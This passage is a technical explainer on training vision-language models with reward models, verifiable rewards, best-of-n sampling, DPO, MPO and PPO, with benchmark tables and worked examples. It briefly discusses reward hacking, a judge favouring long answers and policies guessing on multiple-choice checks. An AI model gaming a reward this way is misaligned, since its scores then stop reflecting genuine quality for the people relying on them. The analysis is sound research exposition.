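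Pairwise comparison alone was not enough, since the judge without extra training made the policy worse on two of the four tests. The judge trained by reinforcement learning improved the policy on all four. Across all four policies and seven benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.1 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning on a scalar reward model. The safety test contributes a great deal to these averages. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on that test rose from 32.0 to 92.0, but PPO with a scalar reward model was enough to raise it to 80.9.

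Performance also rose almost in proportion to the number of answers per prompt, over the range tested, with the trained judge and pairwise averaging, but barely rose with a scalar reward model. A larger group gives the pairwise method more comparisons for each answer but doesn't change the score a scalar model gives it.

### Rewards from preferences and rewards from checks

When a question has a known answer, a program can supply the reward. The policy might earn 1 for the right number of chairs and 0 for any other number. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. PPO and GRPO work as before, except that $r$ comes from the program.

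Confident or flattering prose doesn't affect the result of a check of this kind, and the check needs no preference data. But it usually covers only the final result, so a policy that guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options earns full reward a quarter of the time. The check also can't score responses to open-ended requests, such as the one for an Instagram post.

Checks can also leave GRPO with no training signal. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. Developers therefore look for questions that the policy sometimes answers correctly. The Qwen team had a preliminary Qwen3-VL answer each visual question 16 times and discarded the question if every answer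 was wrong. About 30,000 questions remained from much larger collections. Before training each model, the team also removed questions that the model answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. STEP3-VL-10B's developers used 24 attempts per question for the same purpose.

Some developers drop the divergence penalty when they train on checkable answers. This makes sense if the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, because an accurate check stays reliable however far the policy moves. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) dropped the penalty for a model that handles text, images, video and audio. For the first 500 of 1,200 training steps, 80 percent of the reward depended on whether the answer had the required format. After that, 90 percent depended on whether the answer was correct.

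Gulhane and Indurthi combined rule-based rewards with a reward model in a single training run. They used 21,192 questions. A rule scored the about 16,000 with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, and Skywork-VL Reward scored the 5,000 open-ended ones. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, they compared this with using the reward model for every question.

| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista |
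|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 |
| Reward model for every question | 41.0 | 22.3 | 63.7 |
| Rules where possible, reward model elsewhere | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 |

On average, the reward model alone added 3.1 points and the combination added 5.8. Gulhane and Indurthi found that the reward model tended to favour long explanations over correct ones. All three tests have known answers, so training on known answers unsurprisingly helped more. The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting model's answers when requests are open-ended.

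Their answers also became shorter during training, the opposite of the problem in LLaVA-RLHF, and this often made them incorrect. In response, they penalized only wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct answer in their group. If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong one with 50 tokens loses reward for the missing 70, up to a limit. With this penalty, the MathVerse score rose from 41.9 to 44.5, but the MATH-Vision score fell from 25.9 to 24.1.

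A third possibility is to grade answers by a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares rubrics with plain checks of the answers on three sets of training questions. Before this training, the Qwen3-VL model averaged 73.5 over the benchmarks. Training with plain checks raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, and training with rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Plain checks alone therefore gave most of the improvement, and rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points.

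### How current open-weight models combine them

Recent technical reports describe far more training on checkable answers than LLaVA-RLHF received, and the distinction between the two kinds of reward has become less clear. After training Qwen3-VL on mathematics and puzzles, the Qwen team trains it on general tasks with rewards from both rules and AI judges. The rules check, for example, whether an answer is valid in a requested data format. For more open tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the text model Qwen3 scores several qualities of the answer against a reference answer. Much like Sun and colleagues' captions, the reference keeps the judge from having to rely entirely on its own reading of the image.

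The same stage deals with faults that are too rare for ordinary training to correct, such as mixing languages or repeating a phrase over and over. If a policy makes such a mistake in one answer in a thousand, most batches contain hardly any examples to penalize. The Qwen team collected prompts that tend to provoke these faults and penalized the faults when they appeared in the answers. For reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the team used SAPO, a newer method that it describes as smooth and adaptive, instead of PPO or GRPO.

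STEP3-VL-10B was trained with PPO, first for correctness and then for preferences. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, the first stage ran for 600 iterations, each with 512 checkable questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 4.9 million answers. The second ran for 300 iterations, each with 512 open-ended prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of about 1.2 million. A further 500 iterations on checkable questions trained the model to combine several of its own attempts into one answer.

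Its checks do more than match strings. When the model has to locate an object, the reward is higher the closer its point or box is to the true one. For general visual questions, the language model GPT-OSS-120B judges whether the answer is right. It recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions and can reject a correct result that rests on faulty reasoning. This reintroduces a learned judge that makes its own errors, but judging whether two expressions are equal is much easier than judging which of two descriptions people would prefer.

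In the preference stage, a generative reward model compares each answer with one written by a stronger model, reasoning about the two before giving a score. The developers took prompts from public sites where people vote on answers, and kept only those without a checkable answer. They penalized unjustified certainty and replies in the wrong language, and gave no reward to answers with an invented reference or link. They put this stage after the training on checkable answers so that the model would first learn to reason well and then learn to express itself in ways people like.

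*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the newest example, describes a visual reasoning stage that relies only on programs that check the mathematics, the chosen option or the exact wording. It uses GRPO on questions about charts, documents, geometry and text in images, with 256 prompts per update and 16 answers to each. The first part of this stage used 16,090 examples and ran for 114 updates. The second used 13,848, most of them about charts, and ran for only 20. The training used 128 GPUs despite its modest length.

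## Training on selected answers: methods between the two

Several methods lie between best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning. Most sample and select answers once, or in a few rounds, and then train the policy so that a single sampled answer is about as good as one selected from several.

### Imitating the best answer

The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, treats best-of-*n* answers as demonstrations. A developer draws *n* answers to each training prompt, keeps only the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the policy on it with the ordinary supervised loss. The developer needs the reward model only to choose the data.

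*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this supervised loss differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi)$ only by a constant, where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of answers that best-of-*n* returns. Perfect training would therefore end at $\pi = \pi^{(n)}$. In the motorcycle example, a perfectly trained policy would give the right reply 56 percent of the time with one sample, as best-of-16 does.

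In practice, the trained policy doesn't match best-of-*n* exactly, and the direction of the divergence minimized in training affects how it differs. The direction used here heavily penalizes a policy that gives too little probability to an answer best-of-*n* might return, but only lightly penalizes one that keeps some probability on mediocre answers. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) tried the method on a text model in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* and found that it gained too little reward for how far it moved the model from the original.

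### Distilling best-of-n

Amini and colleagues minimize the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)})$, which penalizes the policy for answers that best-of-*n* would rarely return. If no answers repeat or tie, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) - (n-1)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln u(y)] - \ln n$$

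Dividing by $n - 1$ and reversing the sign gives the usual reinforcement learning objective, with $\ln u$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Best-of-16 is therefore the optimal policy for this reward when $\beta$ is about 0.07.

This reward is −4.6 for an answer at the first percentile, −0.69 for a median answer and 0 for the best, so the policy gains more by avoiding bad answers than by looking for excellent ones. The reward also depends only on rank, so a bad answer that ranks first gets the same reward whether the reward model scored it 0.1 or 10 points above the rest. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make reward hacking less likely, though neither can correct a wrong ranking.

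To estimate $u$, Amini and colleagues sample answers from the base policy in advance and count how many score lower than the answer being evaluated. About 200 samples per prompt were enough, and 32 gave competitive results. They train with PPO, which samples from the current policy and makes low-ranking answers less likely. Raising *n* takes no extra samples because it only changes a number in the formula.

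In their first test, GPT-2, an early language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They trained policies with several methods and many penalty strengths, and kept each policy unless another trained policy had both a higher win rate and a lower divergence. Variational best-of-*n* produced 50 percent of the policies they kept, DPO 42 percent and PPO 4 percent. When they used average reward instead of win rate, the shares were 50, 10 and 33 percent respectively. True best-of-*n* still did better than the trained policies.

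The second test was summarizing Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and *n* = 100. A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the summaries. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature, and variational best-of-*n* came closest to it overall. Variational best-of-*n* was clearly ahead of PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and about level with it at 0.75 and 1. The gap between variational best-of-*n* and best-of-100 can still be large. For one post that Amini and colleagues reproduce, the larger reward model scored the base policy's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-*n*'s 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18.

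BOND, from Google DeepMind, minimizes a weighted sum of the two divergences and trains in repeated rounds with a small *n* instead of once with a large one. Best-of-2 sampling from a policy that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 sampling from the original policy, and each further round doubles the number again. In the motorcycle example, four rounds that each matched best-of-2 exactly would raise the chance of the right reply from 5 percent to 10, 19, 34 and then 56 percent.

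The practical version of BOND draws one answer per prompt from the policy and two from an anchor, a model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the policy's. The policy learns to imitate the better anchor answer and gets a penalty if its own answer scores below both. In Sessa and colleagues' tests on Gemma 7B, a text model, BOND reached a higher reward for the same divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm run at any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train several released text models, including Gemma 1.1.

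The results for variational best-of-*n* and BOND all come from text models. The mathematics also allows images, which would be part of the prompt, but a reward model that misreads the image would give both methods the wrong ranks to learn from. How much either method would improve a VLM is an open question.

### From the optimal policy to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the penalized objective. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives

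$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. DPO then puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes the usual loss for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

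The implicit reward $\hat r$ replaces the reward head's score. Training needs only the policy, a frozen copy of the base policy and a fixed set of pairs.

In the motorcycle example, both implicit rewards start at zero, so the predicted probability that people prefer the right reply is 0.5. Suppose 69 percent of people prefer it, which corresponds to the earlier reward gap of 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the right reply 99.4 percent of the time, as in the reinforcement learning calculation. If all the labels favour the right reply, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the wrong reply's probability towards zero.

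Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its strength is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to favor the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO in text experiments with models of up to six billion parameters.

### Best and worst of n as a pair

People can label DPO's preference pairs, or a reward model can score *n* sampled answers, with the highest-scoring one used as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. In the second case, all the scoring is finished before training starts.

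A larger *n* isn't always better for this purpose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that increasing *n* widens the gap within each pair, which makes each comparison more informative, but narrows the range of comparisons. Both answers come from the middle half of the policy's quality range only if all *n* samples do, which has a probability of 25 percent for two samples, 1.6 percent for six and 0.002 percent for sixteen. With a large *n*, the training data therefore contains almost no comparisons between a decent answer and a slightly better one. They recommend a large *n* when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck. They studied reward models, but DPO uses the same loss, so the trade-off presumably applies to it too.

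Chen, Huang and colleagues tested such pairs on a VLM, using the reward model that scores answers on selected criteria. LLaVA-OneVision-7B generated six answers to each question from the LLaVA-RLHF data at temperature 0.7. Pairing the best answer to each question with the worst gave about 14,000 pairs, and the researchers trained the model on them with DPO for three epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. They compared the result with training on pairs chosen by other reward models.

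| Reward model that chose the pairs | Its VL-RewardBench macro average | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 90.3 | 54.9 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 44.0 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.9 |
| MM-RLHF reward model | 51.0 | 101.4 | 67.1 | 4.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 68.8 | 101.9 | 68.2 | 4.2 |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues' model | 71.8 | 101.9 | 68.3 | 4.2 |

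The gains over the original policy are large, but the choice of reward model made little difference. Chen, Huang and colleagues say their model supplies better pairs, but training on them gave nearly the same results as training on pairs from Skywork-VL Reward. Pairs from the MM-RLHF model did almost as well, even though that model scores 21 points lower on VL-RewardBench. Telling the best of six answers from the worst is probably much easier than the benchmark's comparisons. The experiment has no run with randomly chosen pairs, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on an accurate reward model.

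### A panel of models that grade one another

Panel of Peers, the method in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025), uses three VLMs of similar ability and no dedicated reward model. All three were trained with LLaVA-1.5's recipe and use the same image encoder, but their language models differ: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

A round starts with a million images and questions from a public collection, without the reference answers. Each of the three models writes 15 answers to a question, which makes 45 candidates. Every model then grades all the candidates from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. A candidate's score is the sum of its five grades, rescaled so that the maximum is 1 and averaged over the three models. The best and worst candidates for each question form a pair, unless the best scores below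 0.85, which leaves about 300,000 pairs.

All three models train on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no base policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and sets a target for the minimum gap between them. The updated models then write and grade new answers in the next round. Collecting the pairs took about 80 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 10 hours to train each model.

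| Average over 15 benchmarks | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| After round 1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| After round 2 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| After round 3 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 58.2 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and Hernandez and colleagues report a plateau after the third. Fine-tuning the Vicuna model on the collection's reference answers to 900,000 questions gave an average of only 54.0. The panel's selected answers were evidently better training data than the reference answers, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as short and noisy.

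Results on individual benchmarks varied widely, though. The Vicuna model rose from 66.8 to 86.4 on ScienceQA, one of four benchmarks whose training questions were in the data. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, it rose only from 86.1 to 87.0. On RealWorldQA it first improved and then fell to 53.0, below its starting score of 54.8. On HallusionBench, a harder hallucination test, it rose from 27.6 to 35.3. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the new answers.

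Variety among the models helped. The results were worse when Vicuna wrote all the candidates and the panel only judged them. Hernandez and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the best answers alone. This matched SimPO on average but did not reduce hallucination or improve scores on the tests that depend most on vision. They think a model learns from the rejected answers which hallucinations to avoid.

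### Mixed preference optimization

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If that answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's drops to a tenth of its earlier value, the difference between their implicit rewards still grows, which lowers the loss. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* that VLMs trained with DPO on large preference datasets could become repetitive and reason poorly.

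Their remedy, mixed preference optimization (MPO), adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w_q\big[\ln \sigma(\hat r(y_w) - \delta) + \ln \sigma(\delta - \hat r(y_l))\big] - w_g \frac{\ln \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second term applies to each answer separately, much as Gunjal and colleagues' fine-grained DPO applies to single segments. It pushes the preferred answer's implicit reward above $\delta$, a moving average of earlier implicit rewards, and the rejected answer's below $\delta$. The third term is the supervised loss on the preferred answer, divided by the answer's length in tokens.

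The method needs no reward model, because Wang, Chen and colleagues built the preference pairs in other ways. For 2.5 million pairs, they had InternVL2 models solve questions with known answers, then paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. For another 750,000, they had the model write an answer, kept the first half, and had the model finish it without the image. The original became the preferred answer and the new version the rejected one, since it was likely to contain more hallucinations. In a separate test, training with rejected answers made this way lowered the share of InternVL2-8B's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 18.4 to 7.6 percent. Using RLAIF-V's more elaborate procedure, which checks claims one by one, lowered it to 7.3 percent.

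To find out what the rejected answers contribute, they also fine-tuned InternVL2-8B on only the preferred answers from the same pairs. The table shows scores with step-by-step reasoning. M3CoT tests reasoning across several subjects, and MathVista tests visual mathematics.

| Training of InternVL2-8B | M3CoT | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 |
| Supervised, preferred answers only | 67.8 | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
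| MPO, both answers | 79.2 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 |

MPO did better on all four tests. The gap is largest on M3CoT, which also supplied questions for the training pairs, so the other three columns are more reliable evidence. In further tests on M3CoT, DPO and its variants hardly improved step-by-step reasoning until the researchers added the supervised term.

Developers of open VLMs adopted MPO quickly. In *InternVL3* (2025), it is the second stage of post-training, after supervised fine-tuning. In *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025), on VLMs for mobile phones, MPO trains the models that answer directly, and GRPO trains those that reason at length before answering. NVIDIA's developers still used MPO in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for a model that handles text, images, video and audio. They sampled answers to visual prompts, labelled them by correctness, and applied the DPO term and the term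 for single answers before several stages of reinforcement learning. Pairs labelled by correctness contain no human preference, so despite its name, MPO often serves the same purpose as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### When fixed pairs go stale

The main objection to DPO and related methods is that the preference pairs stay the same while the policy changes. After some training, the policy may no longer make the mistakes in the rejected answers, and it may make new ones that no pair covers. How much this objection applies depends on where a method gets its answers.

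| Method | Source of the training answers | Reward model | What happens to rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best of *n* | Policy before training | Chooses the answers | Not used |
| DPO, one round | Policy before training, or another source | Chooses the pairs, unless people do | Become less likely |
| MPO | Policy before training, or another model | Usually none | Become less likely |
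| Panel of Peers | All three policies, renewed each round | The policies themselves | Become less likely |
| Variational best-of-*n* | Current policy | Ranks every answer | Low-ranking answers become less likely |
| BOND | Current policy and its anchor | Compares every answer | Policy's answer gets a penalty if it loses to both anchor answers |

Preference pairs can be a poor match for the policy from the start if another model or a person wrote the answers. AndesVL's developers, for instance, reused the preference data that Wang, Chen and colleagues had built from InternVL2's answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can't teach a preferred answer whose probability under the starting policy is practically zero. The optimal policy multiplies each of the starting policy's probabilities by a factor, which leaves a probability of zero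 unchanged.

A related problem is that the updates can become weak while the preferred answer is still very unlikely. Suppose the preferred answer is a long description written by a person, and training raises the policy's probability of writing it from $e^{-300}$ to $e^{-200}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward rises by 10. If the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, the strength of the update drops from 0.5 to 0.00005, although the policy will still almost never write that description. As a partial remedy for pairs from an unknown source, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the base policy on the preferred answers before DPO begins.

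The more general solution is to sample again. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes a loop for VLMs in which the current policy generates several answers per image and a trained classifier estimates how likely each is to contain a hallucination. These estimates determine the preferred and rejected answers, the policy trains on them, and the loop repeats until the policy stops improving. Panel of Peers also resamples, though most of its gain came from the first round.

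Fresh samples also have a weakness, since comparing them can't correct a mistake the policy makes every time. If the policy always describes a rider on the motorcycle, both answers in a pair will mention one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* makes this point and adds that the approach needs a lot of data and several rounds. *InCo-DPO* (2025) describes a trade-off between answers the policy is likely to produce and answers of high quality, and combines the two by having one source continue text from the other.

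Some developers train on fixed pairs to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with MPO because it takes little compute and several models can share the same sampled answers. They followed it with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that samples from the current policy, because they expect training on fixed answers to reach its limit sooner. Models that had gone through MPO needed fewer reinforcement learning steps and ended with better results.

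## What each technique gains with the same reward model

Researchers can compare best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning by using the same reward model for both and comparing their answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such comparisons can be valid even though best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the model's weights, because its answers still have a measurable KL divergence from another policy's. Comparing the techniques fairly means measuring how much reward each earns at the same divergence.

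### Three captions

Suppose a base policy can write three captions for an image. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and the policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average reward of 0.70. Best-of-4 returns the worst caption only if all four samples are that caption, which has a probability of $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. It returns the best caption if at least one sample is that caption, which has a probability of $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.590$. It returns the middle caption with the remaining probability of 0.347.

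The optimal policy for reinforcement learning multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta$ at about 0.72, it diverges from the base policy as much as best-of-4 does.

| | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Optimal policy, $\beta \approx 0.72$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst caption (reward 0) | 50.0% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Middle caption (reward 1) | 30.0% | 34.7% | 24.5% |
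| Best caption (reward 2) | 20.0% | 59.0% | 65.3% |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

No policy with this divergence can earn a higher average reward than the optimal policy, but best-of-4 achieves 97 percent of the optimal policy's gain. Best-of-4 avoids the worst caption more reliably, while the optimal policy writes the best one more often. Against a fresh caption from the base policy, both win about 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win. At equal divergence, even perfect reinforcement learning would add almost no reward over best-of-4 here, though it would need only one sample per request instead of four.

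Real training may not reach the optimal policy. The formula for that policy sets the probability of every answer to every prompt separately, but a training run uses a single set of weights for all prompts and learns from a few sampled answers to each. If the best caption isn't among those samples, they provide no direct evidence for raising its probability. Developers may also stop training while the policy is still well short of the optimum.

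### How far training falls short

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured this shortfall in text models. They first derived how much reward the optimal policy gains. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward equals $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}) + \beta \ln Z$. Averaging this over the optimal policy's answers, then over the base policy's answers, and subtracting the second average from the first removes $Z$:

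$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

For the three captions, the two divergences are 0.56 and 0.62. Their sum times 0.72 is 0.85, which is the gain from 0.70 to 1.55.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the optimal policy's average reward from the base policy's answers, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. A thousand answers per prompt were usually enough. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ gives the highest possible reward at each divergence from the base policy, without any further training.

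They compared this limit with the results of four methods on two tasks. A model with one billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and one with seven billion learned to respond safely to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Best-of-*n* sampling stayed on or close to the limit at every divergence, with *n* ranging from 1 to 10,000. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it, although the researchers tried many training settings and reported the best runs. They don't settle on a cause, but suggest that training may use too few samples per prompt or that the rewards may be badly calibrated.

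These experiments used the same reward model to optimize and score the answers, so they show how efficiently each method raises the score, not whether people would like the answers. Best-of-*n* needed almost 10,000 samples per request to follow the limit to the largest divergences. At the values of *n* developers normally use, it reaches only the lower part of the curve.

### Training one reward model in three phases

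The most direct comparison on VLMs is still in *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), which used one reward model for both best-of-8 sampling and PPO, starting from the same base policies. The paper's main aim was to build a better reward model despite the shortage of visual preference data, by training it on text preferences first.

They started from LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained it in three phases, all with the usual loss for preference data:

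1. Text preferences. The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 instructions with four ranked answers each, which yields more than 340,000 pairs.
2. Captions in place of images. Each example asks about an image, but the model receives a written description of it. People had already captioned the photographs from COCO, and GPT-4o-mini described the other images.
3. Images. The model learns from RLAIF-V's roughly 83,000 preference pairs, now with the pictures themselves.

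The caption phase lets a reward model that has only judged text learn two skills separately. It first learns to judge answers to questions about scenes and objects, using facts written in captions, and later learns to get the relevant facts from images.

More text data didn't always help, because some text preferences conflict with what people want from answers about images. So for each pair, Wang, Gan and colleagues computed the gradient of the reward model's loss, which shows how training on that pair would change the weights. They compared gradients using optimal transport, a measure of the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, and kept the pairs closest to the next phase's data. They selected data in reverse order of the training phases, first choosing 10,000 caption pairs that resembled the image pairs, then 20,000 text pairs that resembled the chosen caption pairs.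 Using 40,000 text pairs gave worse results than using 20,000.

Best-of-8 sampling from LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.6 on LLaVA-Bench with a reward model trained only on the image pairs, 77.2 with a version of RoVRM that used randomly selected text and caption pairs, and 82.0 with the full RoVRM. Training on 5,000 image pairs after the text phase worked about as well as training on all 83,000 without it.

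In 2026, *MSRL*, from the same first author, trained a generative judge on text, captions and images in the same order, using reinforcement learning in each phase. The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 75.9 percent, compared with 68.8 percent without the text phase and 66.6 percent for a generative judge trained only on the same visual data. The idea behind RoVRM therefore still works with newer models, but these figures measure the judge's accuracy, and a better judge may help best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning by different amounts.

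### Best-of-8 against PPO

For best-of-8, Wang, Gan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, much lower than the 0.7 or 1.0 common in other studies. For PPO, they took 50,000 prompts from LLaVA's demonstrations and ran 15,000 gradient steps. They checked the policy on 1,000 other prompts every 100 steps and kept the version with the highest reward.

The table also includes two versions of DPO. Plain DPO trained the policy on image pairs only. RoDPO took the policy through all three phases, using the same data selection method. Except for the last column, the MMHal-Bench, Object HalBench and AMBER columns show hallucination rates per answer, in percent.

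| Policy and method | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Instruct, win rate | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER, object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.7 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 50.3 |
| Best-of-8 | 82.0 | 61.9 | 40.6 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 53.2 |
| PPO | 78.3 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 80.9 | 56.1 | – | – | 22.2 | 49.6 |
| RoDPO | 83.7 | 73.9 | – | – | 17.6 | 50.7 |
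| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 37.2 | 50.6 |
| Best-of-8 | 89.8 | 78.8 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 22.8 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 81.7 | 65.8 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 65.6 | – | – | 15.7 | 49.2 |
| RoDPO | 86.4 | 78.7 | – | – | 12.8 | 49.8 |

Both techniques clearly improved both policies. With the smaller policy, best-of-8 did better than PPO on both helpfulness tests and had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench. On AMBER, their hallucination rates differ by only half a point, or about five of the 1,004 images. They differ more clearly in coverage, as best-of-8 descriptions mentioned more of the objects in the image than the base policy's did, while PPO descriptions mentioned fewer. PPO's lower hallucination rate may therefore be partly due to describing less.

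With the larger policy, PPO hallucinated less often than best-of-8 on all three tests, but its 3.5-point lead on MMHal-Bench amounts to three or four of the 96 questions. Best-of-8 still led in helpfulness and coverage.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that accepts higher-resolution images. For all four policies, best-of-8 had better coverage and a higher win rate on MM-Instruct, while PPO had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER. Results on LLaVA-Bench were less consistent. Best-of-8 led by 106.1 to 91.7 with the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, but PPO led by 106.7 to 102.4 with the larger one. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so such swings aren't surprising.

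One possible reason for the split between helpfulness and hallucination is that the techniques apply the reward model to different prompts. Best-of-8 uses it to score answers to the test question itself, while PPO uses it to score answers to training prompts, so the policy has to apply what it learned to new questions. LLaVA's demonstrations include many detailed descriptions, which are the task in AMBER, but few requests like the one for an Instagram post in MM-Instruct. This would explain why PPO did relatively well on descriptions and less well on unusual requests. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and training on more varied prompts might narrow the gap.

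The comparison is also uneven because best-of-8 generates eight answers per request and PPO one, and the setup doesn't equalize total compute. Selecting from eight samples adds at most 1.20 nats of divergence, but Wang, Gan and colleagues don't report how far PPO moved the policy. PPO may have earned less reward than best-of-8 at the same divergence, or it may have stopped earlier. Sampling at a higher temperature would also have given best-of-8 more variety to choose from, though possibly worse answers on average. In the human evaluation, people compared RoVRM with the reward model trained only on images, once for each technique. They never compared best-of-8 answers with PPO answers, so the helpfulness scores rest on GPT-4's judgments.

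The DPO rows suggest that PPO didn't get everything it could out of the preference data. RoDPO beat PPO on all four reported measures for both policies and needed only one answer per request. It also had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER than best-of-8, although best-of-8 covered more objects. A better PPO run might have closed some of this gap, which would fit the shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found in text models, but in their experiments DPO also fell short of best-of-*n*.

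### Whether score margins explain the difference

Wang, Gan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs a more robust reward model than best-of-n sampling does, because it depends on the margins between scores as well as their order. They think RoVRM improves PPO because it gives better margins than a reward model trained only on images.

In the caption example, suppose the reward model overrates the middle caption at 1.9, just below the best caption's 2. Best-of-4 still returns the best caption 59 percent of the time because, as Sriraman and Block note, only the order of the scores affects its choice. With $\beta = 0.72$, the optimal policy now writes the best caption only 41 percent of the time and the middle one 53 percent. If the captions' true values are 0, 1 and 2, the policy's average value falls from 1.55 to 1.34, while best-of-4's stays at 1.53.

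It is harder to say whether bad margins explain the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained weaker versions of the reward model by leaving out parts of the method, and used each version for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

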